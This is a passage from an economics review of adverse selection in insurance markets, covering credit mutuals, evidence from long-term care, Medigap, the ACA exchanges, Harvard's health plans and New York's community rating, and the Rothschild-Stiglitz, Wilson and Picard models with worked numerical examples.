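
### A credit mutual with the same pattern

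In *Credit Access and Mutual Risk Sharing*, Lukyanov (2026) finds a similar set of equilibria among borrowers. A mutual raises money for its members' projects, collects the returns and pays every borrower the same amount, even those whose projects fail. It can serve only a limited number of projects, and it admits the safer ones first. Safer borrowers can leave and use an outside lender.

Suppose there are 60 safer borrowers, whose projects earn 10 each on average after costs, and 40 riskier ones, whose projects earn 5. An outside loan is worth 9 to a safer borrower. The mutual can match that only if at least 80% of its projects are safer ones.

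If the mutual has room for 70 projects, it can take all 60 safer borrowers and 10 riskier ones and pay each of them 9.29, so the safer borrowers stay. But if the safer borrowers have all left and riskier ones have taken their places, the mutual pays 5 and no safer borrower wants to be the first to return. A third equilibrium lies between these two, with 56 safer borrowers and a payment of exactly 9. At a capacity of 75, safer borrowers do equally well by staying or leaving, even if all the others stay. Above 75, the mutual pays too little even when all the safer borrowers stay, so the only equilibrium is for all of them to leave. Admitting more of the riskier borrowers has the same effect as raising the share of high risks above 18% in the insurance example.

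Lukyanov assumes that everyone knows which borrowers are safer, so the equal payment creates the problem. Hidden risk is only one reason a pool might treat everyone alike. A law that requires a single premium has the same effect even when the insurer knows each customer's risk.

When borrowers' risks are public knowledge, the mutual has a remedy that an uninformed insurer lacks. With room for 80 projects, it could pay each safer borrower 9 and each of the 20 riskier ones 8. Every member would then do at least as well as they would outside the mutual.

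The two models also differ in who can gain when safer members leave. Nobody else gains when low risks leave an insurance pool, but when safer borrowers leave the mutual, borrowers it had turned away may take their places, although the remaining members lose their subsidy. Lukyanov cites Abramitzky's study of Israeli kibbutzim, communities that pooled their earnings, which found that more productive members were more likely to leave and that collective wealth gave members a reason to stay.

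### Whether low risks really value cover least

The analysis so far assumes that people differ only in their risk, so the safest are the least willing to pay for insurance. But people also differ in how much they dislike risk. If careful drivers and people who look after their health also like insurance more than others do, low-risk people may be keen buyers.

Even a moderate difference can make the full pool an equilibrium again. If the low risks in the population with 20 high risks add 0.02 times the variance instead of 0.01, they will pay up to 28, which is more than the full pool's premium of 20. The critical mass is then 36 low risks. If they would pay more than 60, joining would be their dominant strategy and the coordination problem would disappear.

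Selection is called advantageous when the people most willing to pay for insurance are the cheapest to insure. Average cost then rises as the pool grows, because each newcomer costs more to insure than the members already in it. People have less reason to join when others do, so there is no critical mass.

Einav and Finkelstein show that such a market can provide too much insurance. Suppose half the customers are cautious people who cost 10 in claims and would pay 30 for a policy, and the other half are careless people who cost 20 and would pay 22. Each policy also costs 5 to sell. If everyone buys, the premium is 20, and everyone does buy because both groups would pay more than that. But covering a careless person costs 25 in total and is worth only 22 to them, so the total benefit would be larger if the careless people stayed uninsured.

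#### Evidence from long-term care

*Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (Finkelstein and McGarry, 2006) studies long-term care insurance in the United States. A 1995 survey asked roughly 5,000 people, whose average age was 78, how likely they were to move to a nursing home within five years. Their average answer was 18%, and 16% of them did. Finkelstein and McGarry also reconstructed the prediction an insurer would have made from each person's age, sex and health.

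Among people whom insurers predicted to have the same risk of entering a nursing home, those who put their own chance 10 percentage points higher were about 0.4 points more likely to enter one and 1 point more likely to have insurance. They knew something about their risk that the insurers' prediction missed. The true effect may be larger, since almost half of the respondents put their chance at zero, which can't have been a careful estimate.

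One would then expect insured people to enter nursing homes more often, but they were 2 percentage points less likely to do so, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among wealthy people with no conditions that might lead an insurer to reject them, the insured were about 3 percentage points less likely to enter a home, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

Caution seems to be part of the answer. Compared with others for whom the insurer's prediction was the same, people who always wore a seat belt were 5 percentage points more likely to have the insurance and 3 points less likely to enter a nursing home. People who had more flu shots and health checks showed a similar pattern. But once Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for everything on insurers' application forms, the links between these habits and nursing-home entry were too weak to distinguish from zero. Insurers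 ask about much of the relevant health history but don't appear to use all of it in setting prices.

Wealth mattered more than caution. The richest quarter were 13 percentage points more likely than the poorest quarter to have long-term care insurance and 4 points less likely to enter a nursing home. Medicaid, the public programme for poor people, pays for long-term care only once they have spent nearly all their savings. Poor people therefore have smaller savings for insurance to protect, however much they dislike risk.

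#### Other kinds of insurance

*Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets* (Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry, 2008) compared five American insurance markets. An annuity pays an income for life, so customers who live longer cost the insurer more. Medigap is private insurance for costs that Medicare, the public programme for older people, leaves to the patient. The table compares people who always wore a seat belt with people who didn't.

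| Insurance | Extra chance of having it | Difference in what it covers | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 6.3 points | 4.8 points less likely to die within ten years | Lower |
| Long-term care | 3.7 points | 5.3 points less likely to enter a nursing home | Lower |
| Annuity | 3.0 points | 10.4 points less likely to die within seven years | Higher |
| Medigap | 5.8 points | $99 less in costs that it could cover | Lower |
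| Ordinary health insurance | 5.8 points | 2.1 points less likely to have been in hospital | Lower |

Cautious people were more likely to have every kind of insurance, but whether this helps the pool depends on what it insures. For health insurance and Medigap, some measures of caution were associated with higher costs. People who had all the recommended preventive care had $305 more in costs that Medigap could cover than people who had none, and were 6 percentage points more likely to have been in hospital. Cutler and colleagues therefore find no consistent link between caution and cost in these two markets.

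Medigap attracts healthier customers. Fang, Keane and Silverman (2008), in *Sources of Advantageous Selection*, found that people with it spent $4,000 less on medical care than people without it, but $2,000 more than equally healthy people without it. Income, education and cognitive ability help explain who buys it, but attitudes to risk don't seem to. Fang and colleagues suggest that many older people find the rules of Medicare and Medigap hard to understand. Low-risk people can therefore be keen to buy insurance for reasons other than caution.

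#### Telling the two kinds of selection apart

The usual test for adverse selection is whether people with more cover make more claims than others who face the same prices. Moral hazard can produce the same pattern, since cover may itself lead to more claims. Changes in the premium allow a better test. If the average cost per customer goes up after a premium increase, the people who left cost less to insure than those who stayed, and selection is adverse. Einav and colleagues use the slope of the average-cost curve to test for this.

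*Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* shows that existing customers may take less care when the premium falls, which is a form of moral hazard. Average cost can then rise as the pool grows, even though the newcomers are cheaper to insure than the people who bought first.

Cohen and Siegelman (2009), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, reviewed many studies and found that higher-risk people buy more cover in some markets but not in others, and sometimes only in part of a market. They argue that these results needn't conflict, because people may know little about their risk, fail to use what they know, or differ in other ways that have more effect on how much cover they buy. A single premium should therefore lead to the most adverse selection where people can foresee their own costs and low-risk people aren't especially keen on insurance. Ordinary health insurance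 fits that description better than most kinds of insurance, and most studies of it find adverse selection.

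## How premiums and early enrolment lead to a full or a nearly empty pool

Scheuer and Smetters argue that when a market has two stable equilibria, which one it reaches depends on how much insurers know. If insurers know both the average-cost and willingness-to-pay curves, competition leads to the largest pool that can support itself. If they know only what their current customers cost, the outcome depends on who enrolled first.

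### When insurers know both curves

Suppose that, in the population of 90 low risks and 10 high risks, only the high risks have insurance, at a premium of 60. Each low risk would pay up to 19, and covering everyone would cost 15 per person. The table shows what happens to an insurer that offers a new premium while its rivals keep theirs at 60.

| New premium | Who buys from this insurer | Average cost | Profit per policy | Total profit |
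|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 high risks | 60 | −10 | −100 |
| 20 | 10 high risks | 60 | −40 | −400 |
| 18 | Everyone | 15 | 3 | 300 |
| 14 | Everyone | 15 | −1 | −100 |

An insurer that knows these numbers will cut its premium to about 18. A rival can then win the whole market at 17, and the undercutting continues until the premium reaches 15 and no insurer makes a profit. Scheuer and Smetters model this as a game in which at least two insurers announce premiums at the same time and people then choose among them. The two curves cross more than once, but the game's only equilibrium is the crossing with the lowest premium and the most members, because at any other crossing an insurer could profit by cutting its premium far enough.

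This kind of competition can't create a full pool if a full pool can't break even. With 20 high risks, a pool of everyone costs 20 per person, which is more than low risks will pay. No premium below 60 makes a profit, so the high risks stay on their own however much insurers know.

Even when a profitable cut exists, it can be hard to find. With 10 high risks, the insurer has to cut its premium from 60 to between 15 and 19, and any smaller cut loses money. With 17 high risks, the profitable range is only 18.50 to 19. An insurer that charges 18.75 then earns 25 in total if low risks will pay up to 19. If they will pay only 18.70, it sells to the high risks alone and loses about 700. The insurer can learn little from its own records about what low risks will pay, because it has never had a low-risk customer. Any profit would also be short-lived, because rivals can copy a cut that works.

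Regulation can make such experiments riskier. Scheuer and Smetters (2014) point out in *Could a Website Really Have Doomed the Health Exchanges?*, the first version of their argument, that American health insurers generally can't change their premiums until the next enrolment season. At least two dozen states also require approval before an increase. An insurer that cuts too little or too much may therefore have to bear the losses for a long time. Rules that protect customers from sudden increases may keep premiums high by discouraging insurers from trying lower ones.

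Scheuer and Smetters think real insurers mostly adjust premiums in small steps after a profit or a loss, and they cite several earlier studies that found this pattern. They also searched press coverage of the new American health exchanges and found no suggestion that insurers might respond to a shortage of healthy customers by cutting premiums. Everyone quoted seems to have expected insurers to raise premiums instead, though the press isn't a very good guide to insurers' plans.

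### When the premium follows last year's pool

A price-taking insurer sets each year's premium to match the average cost of the previous year's customers. People then decide whether to buy at that premium.

Suppose the 100 people can buy insurance for the first time, at a premium of 15, and all of them want it. The website keeps crashing. The 10 high risks persist until they get through, but only 45 of the low risks do. The 55 customers have expected claims of 1,050 and pay 825, so the insurers lose 225 and raise the premium to 19.09 for the second year. The website works by then, but no low risk will pay more than 19, so all 45 leave. From the third year on, the high risks pay 60 each.

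If 46 low risks had got through, the second premium would have been 18.93. Everyone would have joined, and the premium would have returned to 15. One more healthy customer in the first year would have led to a full pool instead of a pool of 10, with no change in anyone's risk or preferences. The first year's enrolment is what Scheuer and Smetters call an initial condition.

The market tips so quickly because all the low-risk people are identical. If they differed a little, some would leave each year, and it could take several years to see whether the pool would end up full or nearly empty.

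### Why a market needs three equilibria to get stuck

A bad first year doesn't always do lasting damage. In the evenly spread population from the last section, people's chances of losing 100 range from 0 to 1. If the riskiest share x of people buys this year, next year's premium is 100 − 50x. If a share y of the population is riskier than a given person, that person will pay up to 100(1 − y²), so the riskiest share √(x/2) of the population buys next year.

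| Year | After a very bad start | After a perfect start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 71% |
| 3 | 33% | 59% |
| 4 | 41% | 55% |
| 5 | 45% | 52% |

Both paths lead to 50%. This market also has an equilibrium in which almost nobody buys, but it is unstable because any small group of buyers grows.

In general, a pool grows when its lowest-risk member is willing to pay more than the pool's average cost, because somewhat safer people then find the premium acceptable too. It shrinks when that member is willing to pay only less than the average cost. An equilibrium is stable if slightly smaller pools grow towards it and slightly larger ones shrink towards it. If a market has two stable equilibria, pools just above the smaller one shrink and pools just below the larger one grow, so there must be an unstable equilibrium between them where the direction changes. A market's starting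 point can therefore matter in the long run only if the market has at least three equilibria.

A second stable equilibrium also needs at least one curve that isn't a straight line. The highest-risk person will normally pay at least their own expected cost, so willingness to pay starts no lower than average cost. It then has to fall below average cost as the pool grows and later rise above it again, which two straight lines can't do. Straight lines can work only if bankruptcy lowers the highest-risk person's willingness to pay below their cost. In the 100-person example, average cost falls steeply as the first low risks join and then levels off. Scheuer and Smetters note that much of the earlier research used straight lines for convenience, and so ruled out any role for initial conditions.

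### How likely this is in health insurance

Medical spending is so concentrated that the average-cost curve bends sharply. In the 2010 American data that Scheuer and Smetters used, the half of adults under 65 with the lowest spending cost only about $212 each. In the calculation, everyone faces the same possible loss, equal to the average spending of the costliest 5%. That 5% are certain to incur the loss, while the lower-spending half have roughly a 1 in 180 chance of it.

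A relative risk aversion of 4 gave two stable equilibria, and the tipping point lies somewhere between having the costliest 10% and the costliest 20% of people enrolled. Even the better equilibrium leaves at least three quarters of people uninsured, so the choice is not between a full pool and an empty one.

The researchers repeated the calculation with other groups and other measures of wealth, trying three levels of risk aversion each time.

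| Version | Levels tried | Levels with two stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| All adults under 65, wealth equal to median net worth | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Self-employed people only | 1, 1.5, 3 | 3 |
| Uninsured people only, with half the median net worth | 1, 1.5, 3 | 1.5 |
| Only savings that people can easily spend | 1, 2, 3 | 2 and 3 |
| The same, with savings and risk rising with age | 1, 1.5, 3 | 1.5 |
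| Everyone has a 30% chance of a loss, but its size varies | 1, 3, 5 | 3 and 5 |

Every version has two stable equilibria at some level of risk aversion, but that level varies widely between versions. In the last version, high risk aversion doesn't solve the problem, because people with the largest losses can't pay more than they own. The calculations leave out the fines and subsidies in American law, which could create a second stable equilibrium or remove one.

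Multiple equilibria look much rarer in a rather different model. *Demand Elasticity, Risk Classification and Loss Coverage* (Thomas, 2009) divides people into low risks with a 1% chance of a loss and high risks with a 4% chance. Demand in each group falls smoothly as the premium rises. The elasticity of demand, measured at each group's fair premium, is roughly the percentage of buyers who leave when the premium rises by 1%. If 5% of people are high risk and both groups have the same elasticity, the market has three equilibria only when that elasticity is between 1.33 and 1.40. If 10% are high risk, it has three only if high risks respond less to price than low risks, which Thomas considers implausible.

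At an elasticity of 1.35, insurers break even at premiums of 1.66%, 2.61% and 3.55% of the sum insured. They also come very close at every premium in between, so they can learn little from their profits about whether the premium is too high. At elasticities above the critical range, the only equilibrium is a bad one with few low risks. Thomas finds that most published estimates of elasticity are below that range, which may be why some markets with a single premium work reasonably well.

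The two models disagree mainly because of what they assume about people with the same risk. Scheuer and Smetters' main calculation, which uses medical spending, assumes these people are all willing to pay the same amount, so they join or leave together. In Thomas's model their willingness to pay differs, so only some of them leave each time the premium rises. This smooths the curves and makes extra crossings less likely. Real people surely differ, so Scheuer and Smetters' calculation probably makes a tipping point look more likely than it is. It does show that a tipping point is possible without strange assumptions, but evidence from real markets is needed to determine how likely one is.

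### The failed websites

The Affordable Care Act created health exchanges, websites where Americans without insurance through a job can compare and buy policies. The law forbids insurers to charge people more because they are already ill, and it limits how much premiums can rise with age. The exchanges opened in late 2013 for cover starting in 2014, and many of them barely worked. People with a serious illness had good reason to keep trying to enrol, while healthy people could easily give up.

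Scheuer and Smetters published their theory in January 2014, before anyone knew how the exchanges would turn out. The 2018 version adds the results, using insurers' filings to compare the average cost of a month's cover in three groups of states with its level in the last quarter of 2013.

| Average cost compared with late 2013 | State sites that worked | State sites that failed | Federal site |
|---|---|---|---|
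| First quarter of 2014 | −20% | −6% | −14% |
| Last quarter of 2014 | No change | +51% | +51% |
| Second quarter of 2016 | +10% | +73% | +105% |

Costs usually drop in the first quarter because people hurry to get treatment before their old policy ends. The large gap opened later in 2014 and remained 18 months later, long after the worst technical problems. Scheuer and Smetters conclude that the states with failed sites appear to have settled in a worse equilibrium. They support this by showing that costs had moved similarly in all three groups during 2013, as expected if the failures were largely a matter of chance.

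But the groups differed in other ways that became important in 2014, including Medicaid. If Medicaid covers more people in bad health, fewer of them need private insurance, and the private pool becomes cheaper to insure. Many states that used the federal site, including Texas and Florida, didn't expand Medicaid that year, which may explain a good deal of the 105%.

Medicaid expansion can't explain the difference between 10% and 73%, because all the states that ran their own sites expanded Medicaid. That makes them the better comparison, but there are few of them. The researchers left out Massachusetts because of problems with its data, which leaves five failed sites (Hawaii, Maryland, Minnesota, Nevada and Oregon) and eight working ones (seven states and Washington, DC). The averages give more weight to places with more insured people, and California has more residents than the other seven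 places with working sites combined, so if California was unusual, it could account for much of the result. The published list also appears to count New York as a federal-site state, although it ran its own exchange.

States also differed in whether they extended old policies that didn't meet the new standards. The federal government let them do so in November 2013, and insurers worried that healthy customers would keep these policies instead of joining the new pool. Four of the eight places with working sites refused, including California, as did two of the five states with failed sites, Minnesota and Nevada.

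A more serious problem is that the number of months of cover grew faster in the states with failed or federal sites, whereas a market moving towards a small pool should lose customers as premiums rise. Much of this growth came when enrolment was supposed to be closed. Scheuer and Smetters explain that people could join late if they qualified for an exception, and that many seem to have waited until they were ill. The federal exchange apparently granted exceptions especially readily. Insurers complained about these late customers, and Aetna gave them as the main reason for leaving 11 of the 15 states where it sold policies.

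Generous exceptions for late enrolment could raise average costs every year without any tipping point. The gap would then persist because the rule stayed in place, not because of what happened in 2013. If late enrolment caused the gap, it should have narrowed after the government tightened the rules for 2017, whereas it should have persisted if the states were stuck in a bad equilibrium. The published data can't show which happened because they stop in June 2016.

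Premiums fit the theory only partly. By the first quarter of 2016, premiums collected per month of cover were 52% above their late-2013 level in states with working sites and about 75% above it elsewhere. This difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the difference in costs. Price-taking insurers whose costs had risen by 10% also shouldn't have needed to raise premiums by 52%, unless they had been losing money before. State limits on increases may have held premiums down where costs rose most, and some late customers received treatment without paying their premiums.

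The website evidence suggests that a bad start may have mattered. It gives much weaker support to the claims that the damage was permanent or that these markets had two stable equilibria.

### The plan that collapsed at Harvard

The best-known example of a complete spiral comes from a single employer, Harvard University, which offered its staff a choice of health plans. David Cutler and Sarah Reber studied what happened when Harvard changed how it paid for those plans. According to Thomas's summary of their 1998 paper, the university had been paying a fixed percentage of each plan's premium, then switched to paying the same amount whichever plan an employee chose.

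The way an employer contributes to premiums affects how much more staff pay for a generous plan than for a basic one. Suppose the generous plan costs $100 and the basic one $60. If the employer pays 80% of either premium, staff pay $20 or $12, a difference of $8. If the employer instead pays $48 towards either plan, staff pay $52 or $12, a difference of $40.

Younger and healthier employees at Harvard moved to cheaper plans. This raised the average cost of covering those who stayed in the generous plan, so its premium rose and more people left. Harvard withdrew the plan three years after the change.

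This is good evidence that premiums can follow last year's pool until a plan disappears. It is much weaker evidence that a whole market will empty, because the people who left the generous plan still had insurance, and a plan can collapse without changing the share of people insured. Thomas argues that another plan is a close substitute, so a modest price difference is enough to make people switch. Going without insurance is a much bigger step, and people may accept a larger increase before they take it.

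### New York's single premium

Evidence about whole markets has to come from places where people were free to go uninsured. In April 1993, New York required insurers to charge everyone in a region the same premium for a given policy, whatever their age, sex or health. The rule covered individuals and firms with 3 to 50 employees. Insurers also had to accept everyone who applied.

Young people's premiums rose sharply. Mutual of Omaha, for example, raised its premium for single men under 30 by 170%. Two years later, enrolment was 2.4% lower. This may not have been the beginning of a spiral, because enrolment had already fallen by 8.6% in the six months before the rule took effect, and insurance coverage was declining across the country.

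Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, compared New York with neighbouring Pennsylvania, which introduced no new rules, and Connecticut, which introduced milder ones that still let premiums vary with age. Using national survey data up to 1996, they compared changes for self-employed people and workers at small firms with changes for workers at large firms, which the rule didn't affect. In their preferred comparison, which starts in 1991, the estimated effect of New York's rule on the share of people with private insurance is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of just under 3 percentage points either way. This rules out a rapid collapse but not a small decline.

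Other signs of a spiral were missing. New York's insured population became older, but so did Pennsylvania's and Connecticut's. The same comparisons for each age group didn't show young people dropping out faster than older people.

The kind of insurance people bought did change. Among small firms with insurance, the share offering a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a cheaper kind of plan that restricts the choice of doctors and treatments, rose by 25 percentage points in New York but hardly changed in the other two states. Buchmueller and DiNardo suggest that healthier people responded to the single premium by buying less generous insurance instead of giving it up. Insurers that sold the more generous policies could then have seen all the symptoms of a spiral, much as Harvard did, while customers stayed in the market as a whole.

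Clemens (2014), in *Regulatory Redistribution in the Market for Health Insurance*, followed coverage for longer and reached a less reassuring conclusion. He studied families with children and at least one full-time worker in New York, Maine and Vermont, three states that restricted premiums in 1993. By 1996 and 1997, private coverage among those who depended on the individual and small-firm markets had fallen by about 9.5 percentage points compared with other states. The share with neither public nor private insurance rose from 16% to 29%.

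New York supplied about three quarters of the families in these three states, so the conflict between the studies is real. Clemens thinks they differ mainly because the decline grew from year to year and earlier studies averaged the small early losses with the larger later ones. That is plausible, since a spiral takes time, but the two studies also looked at different kinds of households and used different comparison states. Even on Clemens's figures, the market lost many people but did not come close to emptying. At the worst point, 71% of these families' members still had some kind of insurance.

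Other events complicate any comparison between states. In New Jersey, coverage was already falling before the single premium took effect. Clemens explains that the state paid for hospital treatment of uninsured people through a surcharge on insurers' hospital bills. When a federal subsidy ended in 1988, the surcharge rose and pushed up premiums. More people then went without insurance, which left more unpaid bills and raised the surcharge again. This was also a spiral, but it didn't require healthy people to leave first.

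Curto (2022) reduces the problem by comparing people who live within 25 miles of a boundary between different sets of Medigap rules. The study finds substantial adverse selection in New York, Connecticut and Maine, which require insurers to accept everyone at a single premium, relative to six nearby states with looser rules. The result may not apply to younger people, because Medigap buyers already have Medicare and so risk less by going without Medigap than people who go without any health insurance.

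Coverage in Clemens's three states later recovered, and by 2006 the uninsured share had fallen back to 17%. He attributes much of the recovery to Medicaid, which was covering more sick adults. In his worked example, 300 people differ in their expected medical costs and in how much they value insurance. Charging everyone the same premium reduces coverage from 67% to 3%. If a public programme then covers the 20 costliest people, private coverage can rise to 52%.

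However, that example has a second equilibrium that Clemens doesn't discuss. If price-taking insurers start with only the most costly remaining customers, the premium is $6,300 and 17% of people buy. The next most willing buyers will pay only $6,000, so they stay out, although the premium would fall below $6,000 if nine of these healthier people joined at the same time. Removing the sickest people from a pool can therefore make a much larger pool possible without being enough to bring it about. The three states did regain most of their lost enrolment, so whatever held it down in the 1990s wasn't permanent.

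## How competing contracts split the pool

The models in the last two sections had only one contract, full cover, so insurers could compete only on its premium. Real insurers also choose how much of a loss to cover, for example by setting a deductible, which is the part of each loss the customer pays. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) showed that this choice can break up any pool that high and low risks share.

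In their model, customers know their own risk and insurers don't. Each customer buys at most one contract, and any insurer may enter the market. A set of contracts is an equilibrium if none of them loses money and no insurer could profit by adding another.

### Skimming off the low risks

Take the population of 90 low risks, with a 10% chance of losing 100, and 10 high risks, with a 60% chance. A pool of everyone charges 15 for full cover. If a contract costs P and leaves r of the loss uncovered, its total cost to a customer is the premium, plus the expected uncovered loss, plus 0.01 times the variance of that loss:

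- for a low risk, P + 0.1r + 0.0009r²
- for a high risk, P + 0.6r + 0.0024r².

Now a rival offers to cover 80 of the loss for a premium of 12.

| | Total cost in the pool | Total cost with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 15 | 14.36 |
| High risk | 15 | 24.96 |

All 90 low risks switch and all 10 high risks stay. The low risks cost the rival 8 each in claims, so it makes a profit of 360. The pool collects 150 from the high risks and expects to pay them 600.

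A rival can draw the low risks away from any contract that both types buy. Starting from full cover, giving up one unit of cover costs a low risk about 0.1 and a high risk about 0.6. If the rival trims the cover a little and cuts the premium by an amount between those two figures for each unit removed, it attracts only low risks. It makes a profit because these customers no longer subsidise anyone, so a shared contract can never be an equilibrium in this model.

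### What the low risks can buy

If an equilibrium exists, the two types buy different contracts. High risks get full cover for 60, their fair premium. Low risks would like full cover for 10, but an insurer that offered it would have to sell it to high risks too. So insurers can offer low risks only a contract that high risks don't prefer to their own.

At the low risks' fair premium of 0.1(100 − r), a high risk's total cost would be 10 + 0.5r + 0.0024r². Setting this equal to 60 gives r ≈ 73.8, so low risks can buy only 26.2 of cover, for a premium of 2.62. Their total cost is then 14.91, compared with 19 without insurance and 10 with full cover at a fair premium. They get less than half the benefit of full cover.

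High risks gain nothing from the low risks' loss. They pay 60, as they would if there were no low risks. If they admitted to being high risks, every low risk would be 4.91 better off and no high risk would be worse off.

The small contract removes the low risks' coordination problem because its premium doesn't depend on how many others buy it. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the single-contract market offered. With 20 high risks, the low risks had no insurance in that market, and the small contract raises the total benefit from 480 to 808. With 17 high risks, the single-contract market had an equilibrium in which everyone joined for 18.50. Separate contracts make each low risk 3.59 better off than in that pool, but each high risk pays 41.50 more and the total benefit falls from 1,155 to 748.

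All this assumes that insurers can stop people from buying several contracts. Otherwise, a high risk could buy four of the low-risk contracts and get slightly more than full cover for about 10.50. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that many real policies are void if the customer has another one, or cover losses only up to a fixed total. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later changed the model to let firms and customers choose what information to disclose, and found that an equilibrium always exists (*Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information*, 2018).

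Insurers do sell policies with different deductibles, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. *Adverse Selection in Insurance* (Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra, 2023) explains that moral hazard could produce the same menu, as could running costs that rise with the amount of cover.

### When high risks are few

The separate contracts may not be an equilibrium either. Suppose 10 of the 100 customers are high risks, and a rival offers 70 of cover for 11. The total cost is 14.81 for a low risk and 31.16 for a high risk, so both types prefer it to what they have. Expected claims average 10.50 per customer, so the rival earns 50 in total. But both types now share a contract, so another insurer can profit by offering one that attracts only the low risks. In this example, an insurer can always profit by adding a contract, whatever is already on sale.

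In this example, a single shared contract can draw buyers away from the separate ones when high risks make up less than about 11.7% of the population. Subsidising so few people costs each low-risk buyer little, and in return they get much more cover. The same happens when the two types' risks are close together, or when people are so risk-averse that going without full cover leaves them much worse off.

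An insurer that sells two contracts can upset the separate contracts in more cases than an insurer that sells one. It can charge high risks less than 60 for full cover and pay for the subsidy with profits from the low-risk contract. High risks are then less interested in the low-risk contract, so the insurer can offer low risks more cover. This works whenever high risks are below about 15.6% of the population. Rothschild and Stiglitz report that with a continuous range of risks instead of two types, an equilibrium never exists, because some people's risks are always close enough to make pooling worthwhile.

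This is the other meaning of "unraveling" that Hendren distinguished from Akerlof's. People still want insurance and insurers can still sell it at a profit, so the result is better read as a gap in the theory than as a prediction that the market will collapse. An equilibrium exists if insurers choose their contracts at random with suitable probabilities, but few economists believe that insurers do this.

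### Insurers who expect their rivals to withdraw

The skimming rival in these examples assumes that the old pool will stay open however much it loses. Charles Wilson dropped that assumption. In a Wilson equilibrium, as Rothschild and Stiglitz describe it, no new contract would be profitable after insurers withdrew all the existing contracts that the new one made unprofitable.

With 10 high risks among the 100 customers, the break-even shared contract that low risks like best covers 72.2 of the loss for 10.83. It costs a low risk 14.31 in total and a high risk 29.35. A rival could offer 60 of cover for 8.50, which would cost a low risk 13.94 and a high risk 36.34, so at first it would attract only low risks and earn 2.50 on each. The shared contract would then lose money and disappear, and the high risks would move to the rival. With all 100 customers, the rival would collect 850 and expect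 claims of 900. An insurer that foresees this won't make the offer, so the pool survives.

Wilson's insurers therefore keep both types in one pool when there are few high risks, but offer less than full cover. If the separate contracts are an equilibrium in the original model, they are also a Wilson equilibrium.

Rothschild and Stiglitz call the idea a "peculiar halfway house" because insurers respond to a newcomer by dropping contracts but never by adding any. They also doubt that one small firm in a competitive market would worry about how others will respond. Timing is also a problem, because if the old pool takes a year to close, the newcomer can keep a year's profit and then leave.

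The predicted outcome also depends heavily on what insurers expect. Hajime Miyazaki and Michael Spence kept Wilson's assumption but let each insurer sell subsidised pairs of contracts. With 10 high risks, the high risks get full cover for 35.15, well below their expected cost, and the low risks get 62.1 of cover for 8.97. John Riley assumed instead that insurers worry about new contracts that others might add. An insurer thinking of opening a shared pool then expects another insurer to draw away its low risks, so the separate contracts survive however few high risks there are.

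### Mutuals whose members share the loss

In *Participating insurance contracts and the Rothschild-Stiglitz equilibrium puzzle*, Picard (2009) gets a stable shared pool without assuming that insurers predict one another's reactions. He lets them sell participating policies, as mutuals usually do, which pay a dividend when the insurer makes a profit and require an extra payment, or call, when it makes a loss.

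Suppose a mutual sells the 72.2 of cover for 10.83 and shares any surplus or deficit equally among its members. A rival again offers 60 of cover for 8.50. If only the low risks left, expected claims in the mutual would rise to 43.33 per member, and each remaining member would have to pay an extra 32.50 to cover the deficit. Staying would then cost a high risk 61.85 in total, compared with 36.34 at the rival. The high risks therefore leave too, and the rival loses money.

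The rival could keep the high risks away only by offering very little cover. But the best such contract that breaks even is no better for low risks than the Rothschild-Stiglitz contract, which costs them 14.91 in total, compared with 14.31 under their current policy. The policy itself stops the rival from drawing away the low risks, as foresight did in Wilson's model, because high risks know that their own cover will become more expensive as soon as the low risks leave.

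With participating policies, an equilibrium always exists. If each insurer sells one contract, everyone shares a pool when high risks are few, and the types separate when high risks are many. When the number of high risks is just above the dividing line, both outcomes are equilibria, so a coordination problem returns in this small range. In the example, the market could settle on either outcome with 12 high risks. If insurers can sell several contracts, the only outcome is the one Miyazaki and Spence found, and high risks get a subsidy whenever they are few enough.

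Picard infers that mutuals should be common where low risks subsidise high risks. Mutuals had 41% of the German market at the end of 2006, but that share doesn't show why people join them. In the model, the threat of a call is enough to deter rivals, so nobody ever has to pay one. A real mutual must also be able to collect the call. If high risks who had a good year could refuse to pay 32.50, as members of the village pools could refuse their payments, the threat would not deter rivals.

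### Insurers who copy what works

All these theories require insurers or customers to work out a good deal about one another. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Insurance Markets under Adverse Selection* (Ania, Tröger and Wambach, 1998; journal version 2002) instead models insurers that know nothing about their customers' risks or preferences. Each period, every insurer adds any contract that made a profit for any insurer and drops its own contracts that lost money. Occasionally, an insurer also tries a new contract.

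If new contracts are always similar to ones already on sale, the market ends up with the separate contracts of Rothschild and Stiglitz, even when these are not an equilibrium in the original model. Starting from a shared pool, an insurer reduces its cover slightly and attracts the low risks, and others copy it. The old contract, now with only high risks, loses money and disappears, so the high risks move to the new one. Another insurer then reduces cover a little more, and this can go on until a contract loses money when everyone buys it, and for a while nobody sells insurance. The market recovers when insurers begin to offer two small contracts, one for each type, and improve them step by step.

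Insurers can't undo the separate contracts through small experiments. With 10 high risks, a shared contract has to cover at least 46 of the loss to beat the separate contracts, whereas the low-risk contract covers only 26. An insurer that tries covering 27 or 28 at a similar price attracts the high risks and loses money, so it never discovers that a shared contract covering 70 would have worked. Pairs of contracts in which one subsidises the other don't last either, because insurers drop the one that loses money.

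If insurers try contracts of every kind, the market still settles on the separate contracts when those are an equilibrium. When they are not, almost any set of profitable contracts can arise in the model. Ania and colleagues therefore solve the missing-equilibrium problem only for insurers that are cautious about trying new contracts. Many insurers may be, for the same reason that Scheuer and Smetters expected them to adjust premiums in small steps.

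The theories predict very different outcomes for the same 90 low risks and 10 high risks. The full-cover pool from the single-contract market is included for comparison.

| | Low risks' contract | High risks' contract | Total cost to a low risk | Total cost to a high risk | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, or copying with small experiments | 26.2 for 2.62 | 100 for 60 | 14.91 | 60 | 608 |
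| Wilson, or Picard with one contract per insurer | 72.2 for 10.83 | The same | 14.31 | 29.35 | 969 |
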